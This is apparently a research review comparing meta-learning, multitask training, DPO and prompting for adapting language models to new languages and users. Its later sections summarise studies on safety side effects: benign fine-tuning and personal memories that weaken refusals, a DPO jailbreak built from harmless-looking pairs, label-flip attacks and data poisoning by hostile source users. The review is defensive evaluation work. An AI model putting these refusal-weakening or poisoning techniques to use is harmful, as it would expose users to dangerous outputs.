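The two methods that kept their weights fixed failed to adapt to new tasks. Mandi and colleagues suggest that many earlier successes came from testing meta-learners on variations of familiar tasks, such as running in a different direction. They also cite an earlier result in which fine-tuning beat two meta-learners on Meta-World's held-out tasks.

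However, a policy in this study could identify each task from a single image, so it never had to respond to the same input in two different ways. Multitask training may do worse for readers with opposed tastes, because they want different responses to the same input.

In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) used tasks that overlapped more. They made 154 variants of three simulated bodies by changing the mass or length of a limb, the range of a joint, or the friction of the body parts that touch the floor. They trained a separate expert on each variant. A learner then imitated an expert from 1, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations, and its loss measured how far its actions differed from the expert's.

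They compared five approaches:

- training from scratch;
- pre-training on one standard body and fine-tuning all the weights;
- the same pre-training, but fine-tuning only the last layer;
- first-order MAML;
- multitask training on the same source data as MAML.

To test the last two, they held out one kind of change at a time. For example, a model could train on changes in mass, joints and length, then have to adapt to changes in friction.

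| Body and number of demonstrations | Pre-training on one body | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Hopper, 10 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Walker, 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Walker, 10 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Half-cheetah, 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah, 10 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

MAML's loss of 0.01 on the half-cheetah is probably a misprint, because otherwise its loss nearly tripled when it had ten times as many demonstrations. On the other two bodies, MAML had a clear advantage with one demonstration and a small advantage with ten, and the two methods were about equal with 25 or more. A study that tested only one of these numbers of demonstrations could have reached a different conclusion.

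Multitask training matched or slightly outperformed MAML with one demonstration, and was the best method overall with more demonstrations. The source data therefore helped when demonstrations were scarce, but simulating adaptation during training did not add a clear benefit.

Neither study used preference labels, and newer results are mixed. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025), which also used supervised training rather than preference learning, compared a meta-learning method with ordinary low-rank adapters on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With 50 examples for each of five tasks, the meta-learning method averaged 39.2 and the ordinary adapters averaged 37.8. With 100 examples, the scores were 39.2 and 35.1. The gap grew because the ordinary adapters got worse with more data, so it is important to know how carefully each method was tuned.

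In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026), a meta-learner and a multitask model received the same images and labels. For all four image encoders tested, the meta-learner's internal representations matched activity in people's high-level visual cortex better than the multitask model's did. Training to adapt can therefore change what a model learns, but the experiment did not measure whether the meta-learner needs fewer labels to adapt to a new user.

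*PRISM-X* provides the closest evidence on personal preferences. Most of its personalised model's gain came from general preference training, but the model had trained on the participants' own earlier ratings, so the study did not test adaptation to new people.

### A four-arm comparison

A fair test starts every method from the same base model and gives it the same target pairs. For a language model, it has four arms:

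| Arm | Source pairs | Use of the target pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | None | Fine-tunes the base model |
| Multitask | All, pooled | Fine-tunes the multitask model |
| Meta-trained | All, sorted by objective | Adapts the meta-trained model |
| Prompting | None | Puts the pairs in the base model's prompt |

The multitask arm separates the benefit of the source data from the benefit of training to adapt, provided that it gets about as much computation as the meta-trained arm. The prompting arm shows whether the base model can use the pairs without further training. For a robot policy that can't take a prompt, the zero-reward control is a useful fourth arm instead.

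The developer can then run the comparison in five steps:

1. Divide the objectives into source, validation and test groups, and put whole kinds of objective in the test group.
2. Tune every arm on the validation objectives, with the same number of trials.
3. For each test objective, draw nested sets of target pairs, so that the set of 20 contains the set of 10.
4. Adapt every arm to each set and score it on new inputs. Include a score with no target pairs.
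5. Repeat with different random draws, and report the results for each objective as well as the average.

Holding out whole kinds of preference prevents an easy test from being mistaken for a hard one. If the source readers want summaries of 50, 100 and 200 words, a new reader who wants 150 words has only a new setting of a familiar preference, while one who wants the outcome first has a new kind of preference. Testing both is useful because a company may expect many readers of the first sort and few of the second.

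Without separate validation objectives, the comparison favours the meta-learner, which can choose its step size on source readers while the target-only model has to use some of its fifty pairs for tuning. Any target pairs used for tuning should count towards the label budget.

Testing both models before they train on any target pairs helps distinguish the benefit of a better starting model from that of better adaptation. Suppose the meta-trained model wins 70% of comparisons before training on any target pairs and 72% after training on 50, while the target-only model rises from 50% to 68%. The meta-trained model is still the better choice at 50 pairs, but its lead comes from its better start, since it gained only 2 points from the target pairs while the target-only model gained 18.

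The uncertainty in a comparison depends on the number of test objectives as well as the number of test pairs. If each objective is one reader's preferences, and one method's advantage varies between readers with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over 20 readers has a standard error of 0.9 points. Thousands more pairs from the same 20 readers would not show whether the advantage holds for other readers.

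### Choosing a judge

The judge should be trained on different data from the policies. Lin and colleagues scored their multilingual models with a reward model fine-tuned on the entire preference dataset. If annotators often preferred long answers in such a dataset, both the policy and the judge can learn to favour length, and the judge will then give the policy higher scores for longer answers.

An independent judge can still be wrong about individuals. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o role-played each participant using their profile. It picked the participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings on the favourite 69% of the time.

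GPT-4o was much better at estimating the models' average popularity, and its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human results. But when given the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the opposite of the human ranking. An automatic judge may therefore be good enough to find large differences, but the difference between multitask and meta-trained models can be small.

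A fair comparison should also control for the order in which models are listed and the length of their answers. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed model best 7% of the time. Among the human participants, an extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Developers should randomise the order, report results with and without an adjustment for length, and have the people who supplied the labels judge at least some of the final outputs.

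### How many objectives repay the source labels

The curve over label counts also shows when source data pays for itself. Choose a level of quality, and let $n$ be the number of pairs that target-only fitting needs to reach it and $m$ the number that the meta-trained model needs. If meta-training uses $S$ source pairs, it recovers them at a rate of $n-m$ per new objective, so it uses fewer labels overall once the number of new objectives, $k$, satisfies

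$$k > \frac{S}{n-m}.$$

In a hypothetical case with $S = 48{,}000$, $n = 8{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the threshold is 6.08, so meta-training starts to save labels with the seventh objective. After six objectives it has used 48,600 labels, against 48,000 for target-only fitting. After seven, the totals are 48,700 and 56,000.

The savings per objective are smaller for individual readers. If meta-training with the same source data cuts the number of pairs needed per reader from 200 to 20, it starts to save labels overall with the 267th reader.

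If the source pairs already exist, $S$ is zero for this calculation, and meta-learning saves labels from the first new objective. It also saves human effort from the first new objective when a program can label the source data, as in Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments.

A label from a new reader may also cost more than one from a paid annotator. If it costs $c$ times as much, the threshold becomes $S/(c(n-m))$. With $c = 4$, the hypothetical company would recover the cost of its 48,000 source pairs by the second objective instead of the seventh.

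The formula compares meta-training with target-only fitting. A multitask model uses the same source pairs as a meta-trained model, so $S$ cancels when the developer compares those two. If the multitask model needs 120 target pairs to match the quality the meta-trained model reaches with 100, meta-training saves 20 pairs per objective, and the developer has to weigh that saving against the extra computation.

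## Direct comparisons on language models, from 100 to 40,000 preference pairs

Lin and colleagues' multilingual experiment, published in July 2026, comes closest to a four-arm test on language models. The task is to follow instructions well in the target language. The experiment has target-only, multitask and meta-trained arms at several label budgets, but no arm that puts the preference pairs in the prompt.

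### How the experiment worked

The models were Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion. Most of the data came from Okapi, which has more than 40,000 preference pairs in each of 26 languages. The source languages were usually four of five Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian), and the target was the fifth or, for Gemma, sometimes a language from another family. DPO, multitask DPO and MAML-DPO all used the same target pairs for the final stage of training. Before that stage, the base model was fine-tuned on example answers in the target language for DPO and trained on the source pairs for the other two methods.

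BLOOM's source training ran for 400 steps. Each step combined 40 batches of six pairs, with each batch from a single language, so the whole run made 96,000 draws. Training on the target then took 200 steps of 40 pairs for the budgets of 100 and 8,000 pairs, and 2,000 steps for the budget of 40,000. The model therefore saw each pair about 80 times with the 100-pair budget, but only once with the 8,000-pair budget.

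The judge was a reward model trained on the entire preference dataset. It compared each adapted model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with those of the untrained base model, so 50% means no improvement.

### Results with 100 pairs

The table gives the small model's win rates. The three RLHF columns are for the reward-model version, which has no results for Kannada or Malayalam.

| Target | MAML-DPO | Multitask DPO | DPO | MAML-RLHF | Multitask RLHF | RLHF |
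|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| Catalan | 70.6 | 69.8 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Romanian | 79.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 | 85.2 | 63.4 | 60.3 |
| Slovak | 79.7 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Arabic | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 | 76.9 | 59.3 | 50.7 |
| Indonesian | 76.9 | 63.6 | 49.0 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Kannada | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 | – | – | – |
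| Malayalam | 65.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 | – | – | – |

MAML-DPO beat DPO in all eight languages, but the source of the gain varied. In French, multitask training accounted for 12.5 of the 13.1 points gained, so training the model to adapt added almost nothing. In Arabic, multitask training accounted for 7 of the 22 points and training to adapt for 14.

Linguistic distance from the source languages is a poor guide to how much meta-training will help, although Lin and colleagues see an effect of it here. MAML-DPO led multitask DPO by less than a point in French and Catalan, and by 8 to 21 points in the five languages outside the Romance family. But it also led by 20 points in Romanian, which is a Romance language. The test that adapted BLOOM to French from three groups of source languages showed no clear effect of distance.

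Response length does not explain the ranking in the three Romance languages. Adjusting for length lowered DPO's result in Catalan by 4.5 points, the largest correction, because its answers were about 29 tokens longer than the base model's.

The gains were smaller for BLOOM. With 100 pairs, MAML-DPO led DPO by 5 to 8 points and multitask DPO by 1 to 5. MAML-DPO also matched or beat a system that used GPT-4o to translate the prompt into a language with more data, such as French, and translate the answer back.

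### What happens with 8,000 and 40,000 pairs

These are BLOOM's win rates as the number of target pairs grows.

| Target | Pairs | MAML-DPO | Multitask DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| French | 8,000 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| French | 40,000 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Catalan | 100 | 55.9 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 66.8 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
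| Romanian | 100 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 64.5 | 63.0 | 59.1 |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 65.3 |

Averaged over the three languages, MAML-DPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.3 and then 2.0 as the number of preference pairs grows. It leads multitask DPO by 2.8 and 4.2 points at the two smaller budgets but trails it by 2.5 points at 40,000 pairs. This reversal fits the two-objective example, because meta-training simulated only two adaptation steps, while adaptation at the largest budget took 2,000.

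The size of MAML-DPO's lead at 8,000 pairs depends on a strange result in French, where multitask DPO scored lower with 8,000 pairs than with 100, then rose by 17 points. In the other two languages, MAML-DPO led by only 2.8 and 1.5 points at 8,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues repeated only the 100-pair experiments with several random seeds, so the variation between larger runs is unknown. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each win rate. Multitask DPO's lead at 40,000 pairs is more convincing because it appears in all three languages, but with the small model, MAML-DPO was still ahead by 4 to 10 points.

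### The reward-model version and the headline figure

The paper's abstract reports win-rate improvements of "up to 33.4%". This figure is the 33.4-percentage-point gap in Indonesian between MAML-RLHF (82.1%) and ordinary RLHF (48.7%), using the small 270-million-parameter model and 100 preference pairs. It is the largest gap over a target-only baseline in any language. For MAML-DPO, the largest such gap is 28 points, in Romanian. In Slovak, MAML-RLHF gained only one point over ordinary RLHF.

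Before MAML-RLHF meta-trains the reward model, it meta-trains a model on example answers in the source languages, and for Gemma the policy starts from that model too. Part of the Indonesian gain may therefore come from the policy's earlier training on answering instructions in four other languages, rather than from the reward model. To measure the reward model's contribution, a developer would have to train the same starting policy against each adapted reward model.

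With more data, the results resemble those for DPO. At 12,000 and 40,000 pairs, multitask RLHF beat MAML-RLHF in French by 1.4 and 2.6 points, but MAML-RLHF beat multitask RLHF in Catalan and Romanian by 2 to 5 points. On BLOOM with 8,000 pairs, MAML-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF by 9.5 to 16.4 points, but that comparison did not include multitask RLHF.

### Weak points in the evidence

The small model's DPO baseline barely learned French, even with 400 times as many pairs:

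| French pairs | MAML-DPO | Multitask DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| 4,000 | 66.6 | 65.7 | 56.2 |
| 40,000 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 54.0 |

The DPO baseline was flat in Catalan as well, at 63.5%, 61.4% and 62.9%, but in Romanian it rose from 51.6% to 75.3%. Ordinary RLHF reached 69.3% with 12,000 French pairs, so the model can learn from French data, and the problem is more likely to be the DPO training. The small model was trained on 4,000 draws at both the 100-pair and 4,000-pair budgets, so the second run had more varied data but no more training. Lin and colleagues also chose between only two learning rates, which differ by a factor of 20, and neither may have suited this baseline. Until someone tunes the baseline properly, the 21-point gap at 40,000 French pairs is little evidence about meta-learning.

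The supervised fine-tuning differs too. The DPO baseline first trains on at least 100 example answers in the target language, which MAML-DPO skips. This could help the baseline, but it could also hurt it, since a model can overfit a hundred answers before DPO starts. Scoring the baseline after this stage would show which happened. Multitask DPO goes through the same training stages as MAML-DPO, so comparing those two methods involves fewer confounds.

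The judge and the policies can also share biases, because they were trained on the same dataset. This probably helps both source-trained methods against DPO, since they were trained on pairs from four more languages. There is no obvious reason it would help MAML-DPO against multitask DPO. People did not rate any of the answers.

A model can also have a win rate near 80% and still be of little use if its opponent is poor. In one example, the prompt was a request in Romanian for three marketing strategies. The small base model replied in English, mostly with questions and generic advice. MAML-DPO's reply was mainly in Romanian and mentioned newsletters and online promotion, but it was ungrammatical and repetitive. The small MAML-DPO model answered 3.2% of French school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 1.6% for the base model.

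The count of 100 target labels may be incomplete. For the smaller budgets, BLOOM's adaptation kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If the validation pairs were in the target language, their labels should be added to the count.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much source data it used. The main text gives fewer than 20,000 meta-training samples and attributes the shrinking lead at 40,000 target pairs to the target data outnumbering the source data. The appendix gives 12,000 pairs for each source language, or 48,000 for four. If the appendix is correct, the source data still outnumber the target data at that point, and the explanation is wrong.

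Meta-training reduces the total number of preference pairs needed once the target pairs it saves across languages exceed the source pairs it uses. In Romanian, BLOOM scored higher with MAML-DPO and 100 pairs (62.8%) than with DPO and 8,000 (59.1%), so meta-training saved at least 7,900 target pairs. If it saved that many in every language, the total saved would exceed 48,000 source pairs by the seventh language, as in the earlier hypothetical case, and 12,000 by the second. It saves fewer in French, where DPO with 8,000 pairs scored higher than MAML-DPO with 100.

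### What the theorems say

Lin and colleagues also analyse a simplified policy whose features are fixed, so that training changes only the features' weights. They first prove that MAML-DPO finds approximately the best meta-trained start. They then ask how many gradient steps each method needs to get within a chosen distance of the target's best weights. Their result for DPO against MAML-DPO is

$$\mathbb{E}[t_{\text{DPO}}] - \mathbb{E}[t_{\text{MAML}}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\eta\mu}\ln\left(\frac{R\mu}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

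$\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. $R$ is how much preference training could still lower the DPO loss after supervised fine-tuning, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients differ between languages. The saving grows with $R$ and shrinks as the objectives become more varied.

Take $R = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the formula gives

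$$\frac{\ln(0.05/0.02)}{0.1} = \frac{\ln 2.5}{0.1} \approx 9.2 \text{ steps}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 0.5$ and the result is about −7 steps. A negative lower bound gives no information, so it does not mean that meta-training is slower. For these values the bound is useful only when $\sigma^2$ is below 0.025, and the paper does not report measured values of $R$, $\mu$ or $\sigma^2$ for its languages.

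The derivation has four steps:

1. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the best weights by at most $1 - \eta\mu$. Starting from a distance $D$, about $\ln(D^2/\epsilon^2)/(2\eta\mu)$ steps are therefore enough to get within $\epsilon$.
2. If the loss can fall by $R$ and the curvature is at least $\mu$, the baseline's starting distance satisfies $D^2 \le 2R/\mu$.
3. For a small enough inner step, the meta-trained start satisfies $D^2 \le 4\sigma^2/\mu^2$.
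4. Subtracting the second step count from the first gives the formula.

The last step is a mistake. The first three give numbers of steps that are *sufficient*, but either method might need far fewer, so subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a lower limit on the real difference.

The formula compares two guarantees, not the times that the methods actually take, so it can overstate the saving from meta-training. With $R = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$ as before, the loss could be quadratic with an actual curvature of 1, since the assumption only requires at least 0.1. The baseline would then start at a distance of 1 from the optimum and halve that distance with each step, getting within 0.1 after four steps. Meta-training could therefore save at most four steps, not the nine given by the formula.

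A valid proof would need a lower bound on the baseline's number of steps, and therefore on its starting distance from the optimum. Even then, the theorem would only be about speed with unlimited target data. Both methods reach the same optimum in that setting, so the theorem cannot explain why their win rates still differ after thousands of steps, or how either method behaves when it is trained on the same 100 pairs dozens of times.

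$R$ may not depend on how well the model handles a language. Lin and colleagues argue that languages the model handles badly have a large $R$, and that this is why Romanian and Indonesian gain so much. But when the fine-tuned model is also DPO's reference policy, every log-ratio starts at zero, so the loss starts at 0.693 however good the model is. If the policy can represent the reward behind the labels, the lowest possible loss depends only on how consistently the labels follow that reward, so $R$ would be the same for a fluent model and a poor one.

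Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula would apply equally to multitask DPO. It supports using source data, while a separate theorem covers the benefit of simulating adaptation. That benefit is roughly proportional to the inner step size $\alpha$, and its sign depends on the geometry of the tasks. It is positive when MAML moves the starting point from the multitask solution towards the plain average of the tasks' optima, as in the two-objective example. Lin and colleagues expect this to be typical but do not prove it.

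The benefit disappears as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and for the small model $\alpha$ was at most 0.00025. With such a small inner step, MAML-DPO's training should be close to multitask training, so leads of 20 points in Romanian and Kannada are surprising. Differences in tuning might explain some of them. Rerunning both methods with the same learning rates and several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the lead grows with the inner step.

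### Per-user DPO against prompting and imitation

Adapting to a single user is harder than adapting to a language, for which thousands of labels are available. Few studies besides FSPO compare meta-learning with offline preference optimisation for individuals. FSPO beat plain preference training by ten points on invented users. YNTP-100, the five-day conversation benchmark, compares DPO for individual people with simpler methods but does not include meta-learning.

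Ding and Ito built the pairs from the first four days of conversation. In each pair, the preferred output was the person's real reply and the rejected one was the model's own. The table shows how similar in meaning the predicted fifth-day replies were to the real ones, with 1 as the maximum.

| Method | Qwen3-14B: English | Chinese | Japanese | Llama-3.1-8B: English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
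| No examples | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.189 | 0.395 | 0.386 | 0.144 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.439 | 0.618 | 0.470 | 0.356 | 0.379 | 0.174 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.366 | 0.627 | 0.503 | 0.302 | 0.575 | 0.522 |
| DPO | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.176 | 0.382 | 0.448 | 0.196 |

For Qwen, DPO did no better than a prompt with no examples, while adding the person's earlier replies to the prompt as examples helped in every language. Llama made poor use of the examples, and DPO beat prompting for that model. Supervised fine-tuning was much better than DPO in Chinese and Japanese for both models, but worse in English.

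DPO seems to have hardly changed Qwen, judging by reply length. In English, the shorter of the predicted and real replies was on average 13% as long as the other with no examples in the prompt, 12% after DPO, 48% with examples in the prompt, and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. Length should be one of the easiest things to learn from these pairs, so DPO may have had too few steps or too low a learning rate. The paper does not give its DPO settings.

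The choice of pairs may also have hurt DPO. A person's own words can be very unlikely under the model, and a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that they become likely. Supervised fine-tuning raises their probability directly, which suits a benchmark that scores imitation. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) argues that how well DPO personalises a model depends critically on its training pairs. Its method generates new responses after each pass over the data and selects pairs whose DPO update should also increase the user's satisfaction. This consistently beat standard DPO variants on personalised writing. The YNTP-100 result is therefore evidence against one simple way of making pairs, but only weak evidence against using DPO for individuals.

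### Meta-learned adaptation from example responses

Two other studies from 2026 do include meta-learned arms, but their users supply examples of good responses instead of comparisons. An example contains more information than a preference label because it shows the wanted text, so the number of examples is not comparable with the numbers of preference pairs above.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five examples from a user in an unfamiliar subject area, such as food or finance. Their method meta-trains a low-rank adapter and then penalises movement away from it during adaptation. The strength of the penalty is

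$$\gamma = \frac{1 + \alpha H}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of examples, $H$ is the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant (not the inner step size). With $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 0.5$, one example gives a penalty of 1.5 and five give 0.3, so the adapter can move further as evidence accumulates. This addresses a weakness of ordinary MAML, which has no such restraint when a user supplies very little data.

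An automatic judge compared the answers with reference answers in five subject areas. A baseline that trains a separate adapter for each user averaged 50.5%, and the full method averaged 73.2%. Much of that gap comes from other parts of the method, including a written summary of the user's history and learned vectors that describe the subject. With those in place, the score was 63.4%. Adding ordinary meta-learning raised it to 68.4%, and the adjustable penalty raised it to 73.2%. The study does not test an adapter trained on the same source data without the inner loop, so the five points from meta-learning may partly come from extra training.

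Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) include a baseline of that kind in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. They first train one shared adapter on many users. Their fine-tuning arm then continues training it on each new user's examples, which makes it a multitask model with individual adaptation. A second arm trains an adapter to use examples in the prompt. The third uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. It encodes the user's examples once as a vector and generates a personal adapter from it. To train the hypernetwork, they draw two separate batches from each source user, one to generate the adapter and one to score it, like a support set and a query set.

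The experiments used Gemma models with 1 and 2 billion parameters to write product reviews, Reddit posts and titles for academic papers. The hypernetwork's outputs had the best or nearly the best average word overlap with the users' real texts in every setting. On reviews and posts, it improved on the shared adapter for more than three-quarters of users in almost every configuration. Titles were hard to personalise with any method. Training the hypernetwork takes more compute than training the alternatives, but a phone can then generate an adapter with less memory than fine-tuning requires.

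The ranking depended on the measure. Putting examples in the prompt gave the lowest word-by-word prediction loss on the users' texts, but also the lowest overlap when the model had to write a whole text. Augenstein and colleagues expect only fine-tuning to bring a large improvement for a user unlike anyone in the source data, though they did not test such users separately.

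## Checking what an adapted policy gets wrong

Win rates measure how well an adapted policy serves the target objective, but adaptation can change other behaviour too. A summariser fitted to one reader may get worse in another language, help with a harmful request that it used to refuse, or repeat the reader's mistakes as facts. To find such changes, a developer can run these tests and compare the results with those of the original reference policy:

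| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks in every language the policy serves | Lost skills |
| Harmful requests alongside harmless ones | Weaker refusals, or refusals of ordinary requests |
| Refitting with a few labels removed | Dependence on single labels, which may be wrong |
| Questions in which the user is mistaken, with and without that user's data | Agreement where the user needs correcting |
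| New comparisons from the same user some weeks later | Outdated preferences |

Comparing a meta-trained policy only with its meta-trained start would miss any damage that meta-training had already done.

### Lost skills and weaker refusals

DPO usually harms a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven language models on legal or medical data and measured the relative change in their scores on 28 benchmarks, so a fall from 60 to 54 would count as a 10% loss. Scores fell by 12.7% on average after supervised fine-tuning and by 2.4% to 2.7% after DPO.

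Some losses under DPO were larger than that average. Multilingual scores fell by about 9%, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% for Qwen models and 7.1% for Llama models. A test of general knowledge can miss such losses. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge benchmark but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness.

The DPO data in that study contained 126,000 pairs, most on general subjects. One reader's fifty pairs cover far less, so the average loss could be larger. A developer can add general pairs to the reader's own. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that general pairs made up half the training data and that the DPO stage lowered the average of six general benchmarks by only 0.008. The paper did not measure how much of this stability came from the general pairs.

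In experiments with language models and simulated robots, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets, so developers can use it as an early warning. Adapting a meta-trained model in a few steps may cause less forgetting than a long training run on the target objective alone, but the developer should measure divergence from the model before meta-training, so that it includes the change from meta-training. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and did not cover DPO.

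Supervised fine-tuning matters here because developers often run it before DPO, as Lin and colleagues did for their baseline. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on 1,600 harmless examples per run. Two datasets of general instructions raised the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points, and a dataset of coding instructions raised it by 15. Medical questions and school mathematics mostly had little effect, but mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model.

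Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. Developers therefore have to test the exact model they release, because a safe result from an earlier run is weak evidence that the released model is safe.

Cao and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but refused the harmful ones less often. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds as well as before, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the last position before the answer, and most in the models whose refusals had weakened most.

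This suggests protecting the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal structure involved in refusals during fine-tuning. It preserved refusals much better than its baselines and performed competitively on the new task. Thede and colleagues tested less selective restraints, using smaller low-rank adapters or merging the trained model with the original. These reduced forgetting but also reduced gains on the target task.

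Fitting separate reward models to individuals can also reduce safety. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% when reward models were fitted to two sets of simulated users with conflicting tastes. Scores barely changed for reward models fitted to annotators of Reddit summaries, who mostly agreed with one another. A policy trained on a damaged reward model could do even worse because of reward over-optimisation. In the same study, the meta-learned method GPO adapted best to new users with 30 to 300 pairs, but the safety results came from individually fitted reward models, so they do not show whether GPO avoids the decline in safety.

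Inspecting the preference pairs is not enough to rule out these problems. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that DPO on harmless-looking pairs can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some answers were safe without being refusals. A developer should therefore score both compliance and harmfulness. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends testing every language the model will serve, including those absent from training, and asking a native speaker to read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. It also suggests taking a few dozen of the original model's refusals, adding several copies of each to the training data, and then checking whether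 the fine-tuned model refuses too many harmless requests.

### Adaptation in context can weaken refusals too

Leaving the weights unchanged avoids permanent forgetting, but the added context can still change how a model treats a harmful request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five models three harmless memories from a user's past conversations, then asking them harmful questions. It repeated the test with five systems for storing and retrieving memories.

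| Model | Harmful answers without memories | Harmful answers with memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose most when the memories and the request concerned the same subject, because the memories made the request look justified. The system that stored the most abstract memories caused the smallest increase in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues also reduced the problem by having the model check whether personal context was making a harmful request seem legitimate. They used conversation histories, so prompts containing preference pairs, as in FSPO, would need to be tested separately.

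In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), adding one sentence of safety guidance to the prompt raised the safety rate by more than 10% on average. Long lists of rules, however, made models refuse sensitive but harmless requests.

### Wrong labels matter more when there are few

Suppose all of a reader's $n$ labels favour the shorter summary, and the difference in length is the same each time. Flipping one label reverses its contribution to the first gradient step, so the step shrinks by a fraction $2/n$. One wrong label therefore shrinks the step by 25% when there are eight labels, 4% when there are 50, and 0.005% when there are 40,000.

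Random mistakes are also less likely to cancel out in a small set. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 10% in a set of three, but only about 1% in a set of eleven. A personalised reward model may receive only three labels. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted 59.8% of users' choices with one pair per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth pair brought no further gain.

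Noisy labels do much less harm in large datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when 25% of its training labels were random, and 0.757 when 50% were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, but suggested that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. FB-PbRL's good results with noisy labels likewise came from 2,000 pairs.

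Some corrections for noisy labels need data that a new reader cannot provide. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares against a method that uses 256 or 512 pairs with checked labels to learn how much weight to give each preference pair. A company could collect these checked pairs for a language, but hardly for each reader.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) needs no checked labels. It gives each pair a score for how much damage a wrong label could do:

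$$s_i = \beta\,\big\|\psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)\big\|.$$

Here $\psi$ describes an output by a list of features, so the score is large when the two outputs differ greatly, and swapping the label doesn't change it. The method removes or downweights the $K$ highest-scoring pairs. With only fifty pairs, this may discard the most informative ones, since a large difference between outputs also makes a correct label more useful. Showing those pairs to the reader again, with the outputs in the opposite order, would be better.

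A developer can also refit the model several times, leaving out one label each time. If the model's choices change sharply, they depend too much on the missing label. This is practical for methods that fit only a few feature weights, because each fit takes seconds.

### Poisoned data from source users

Deliberately wrong data can do more harm than random mistakes because the errors all push in the same direction. Meta-training and multitask training increase this risk because one hostile source user could affect the starting model that every later reader receives. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of poisoned data.

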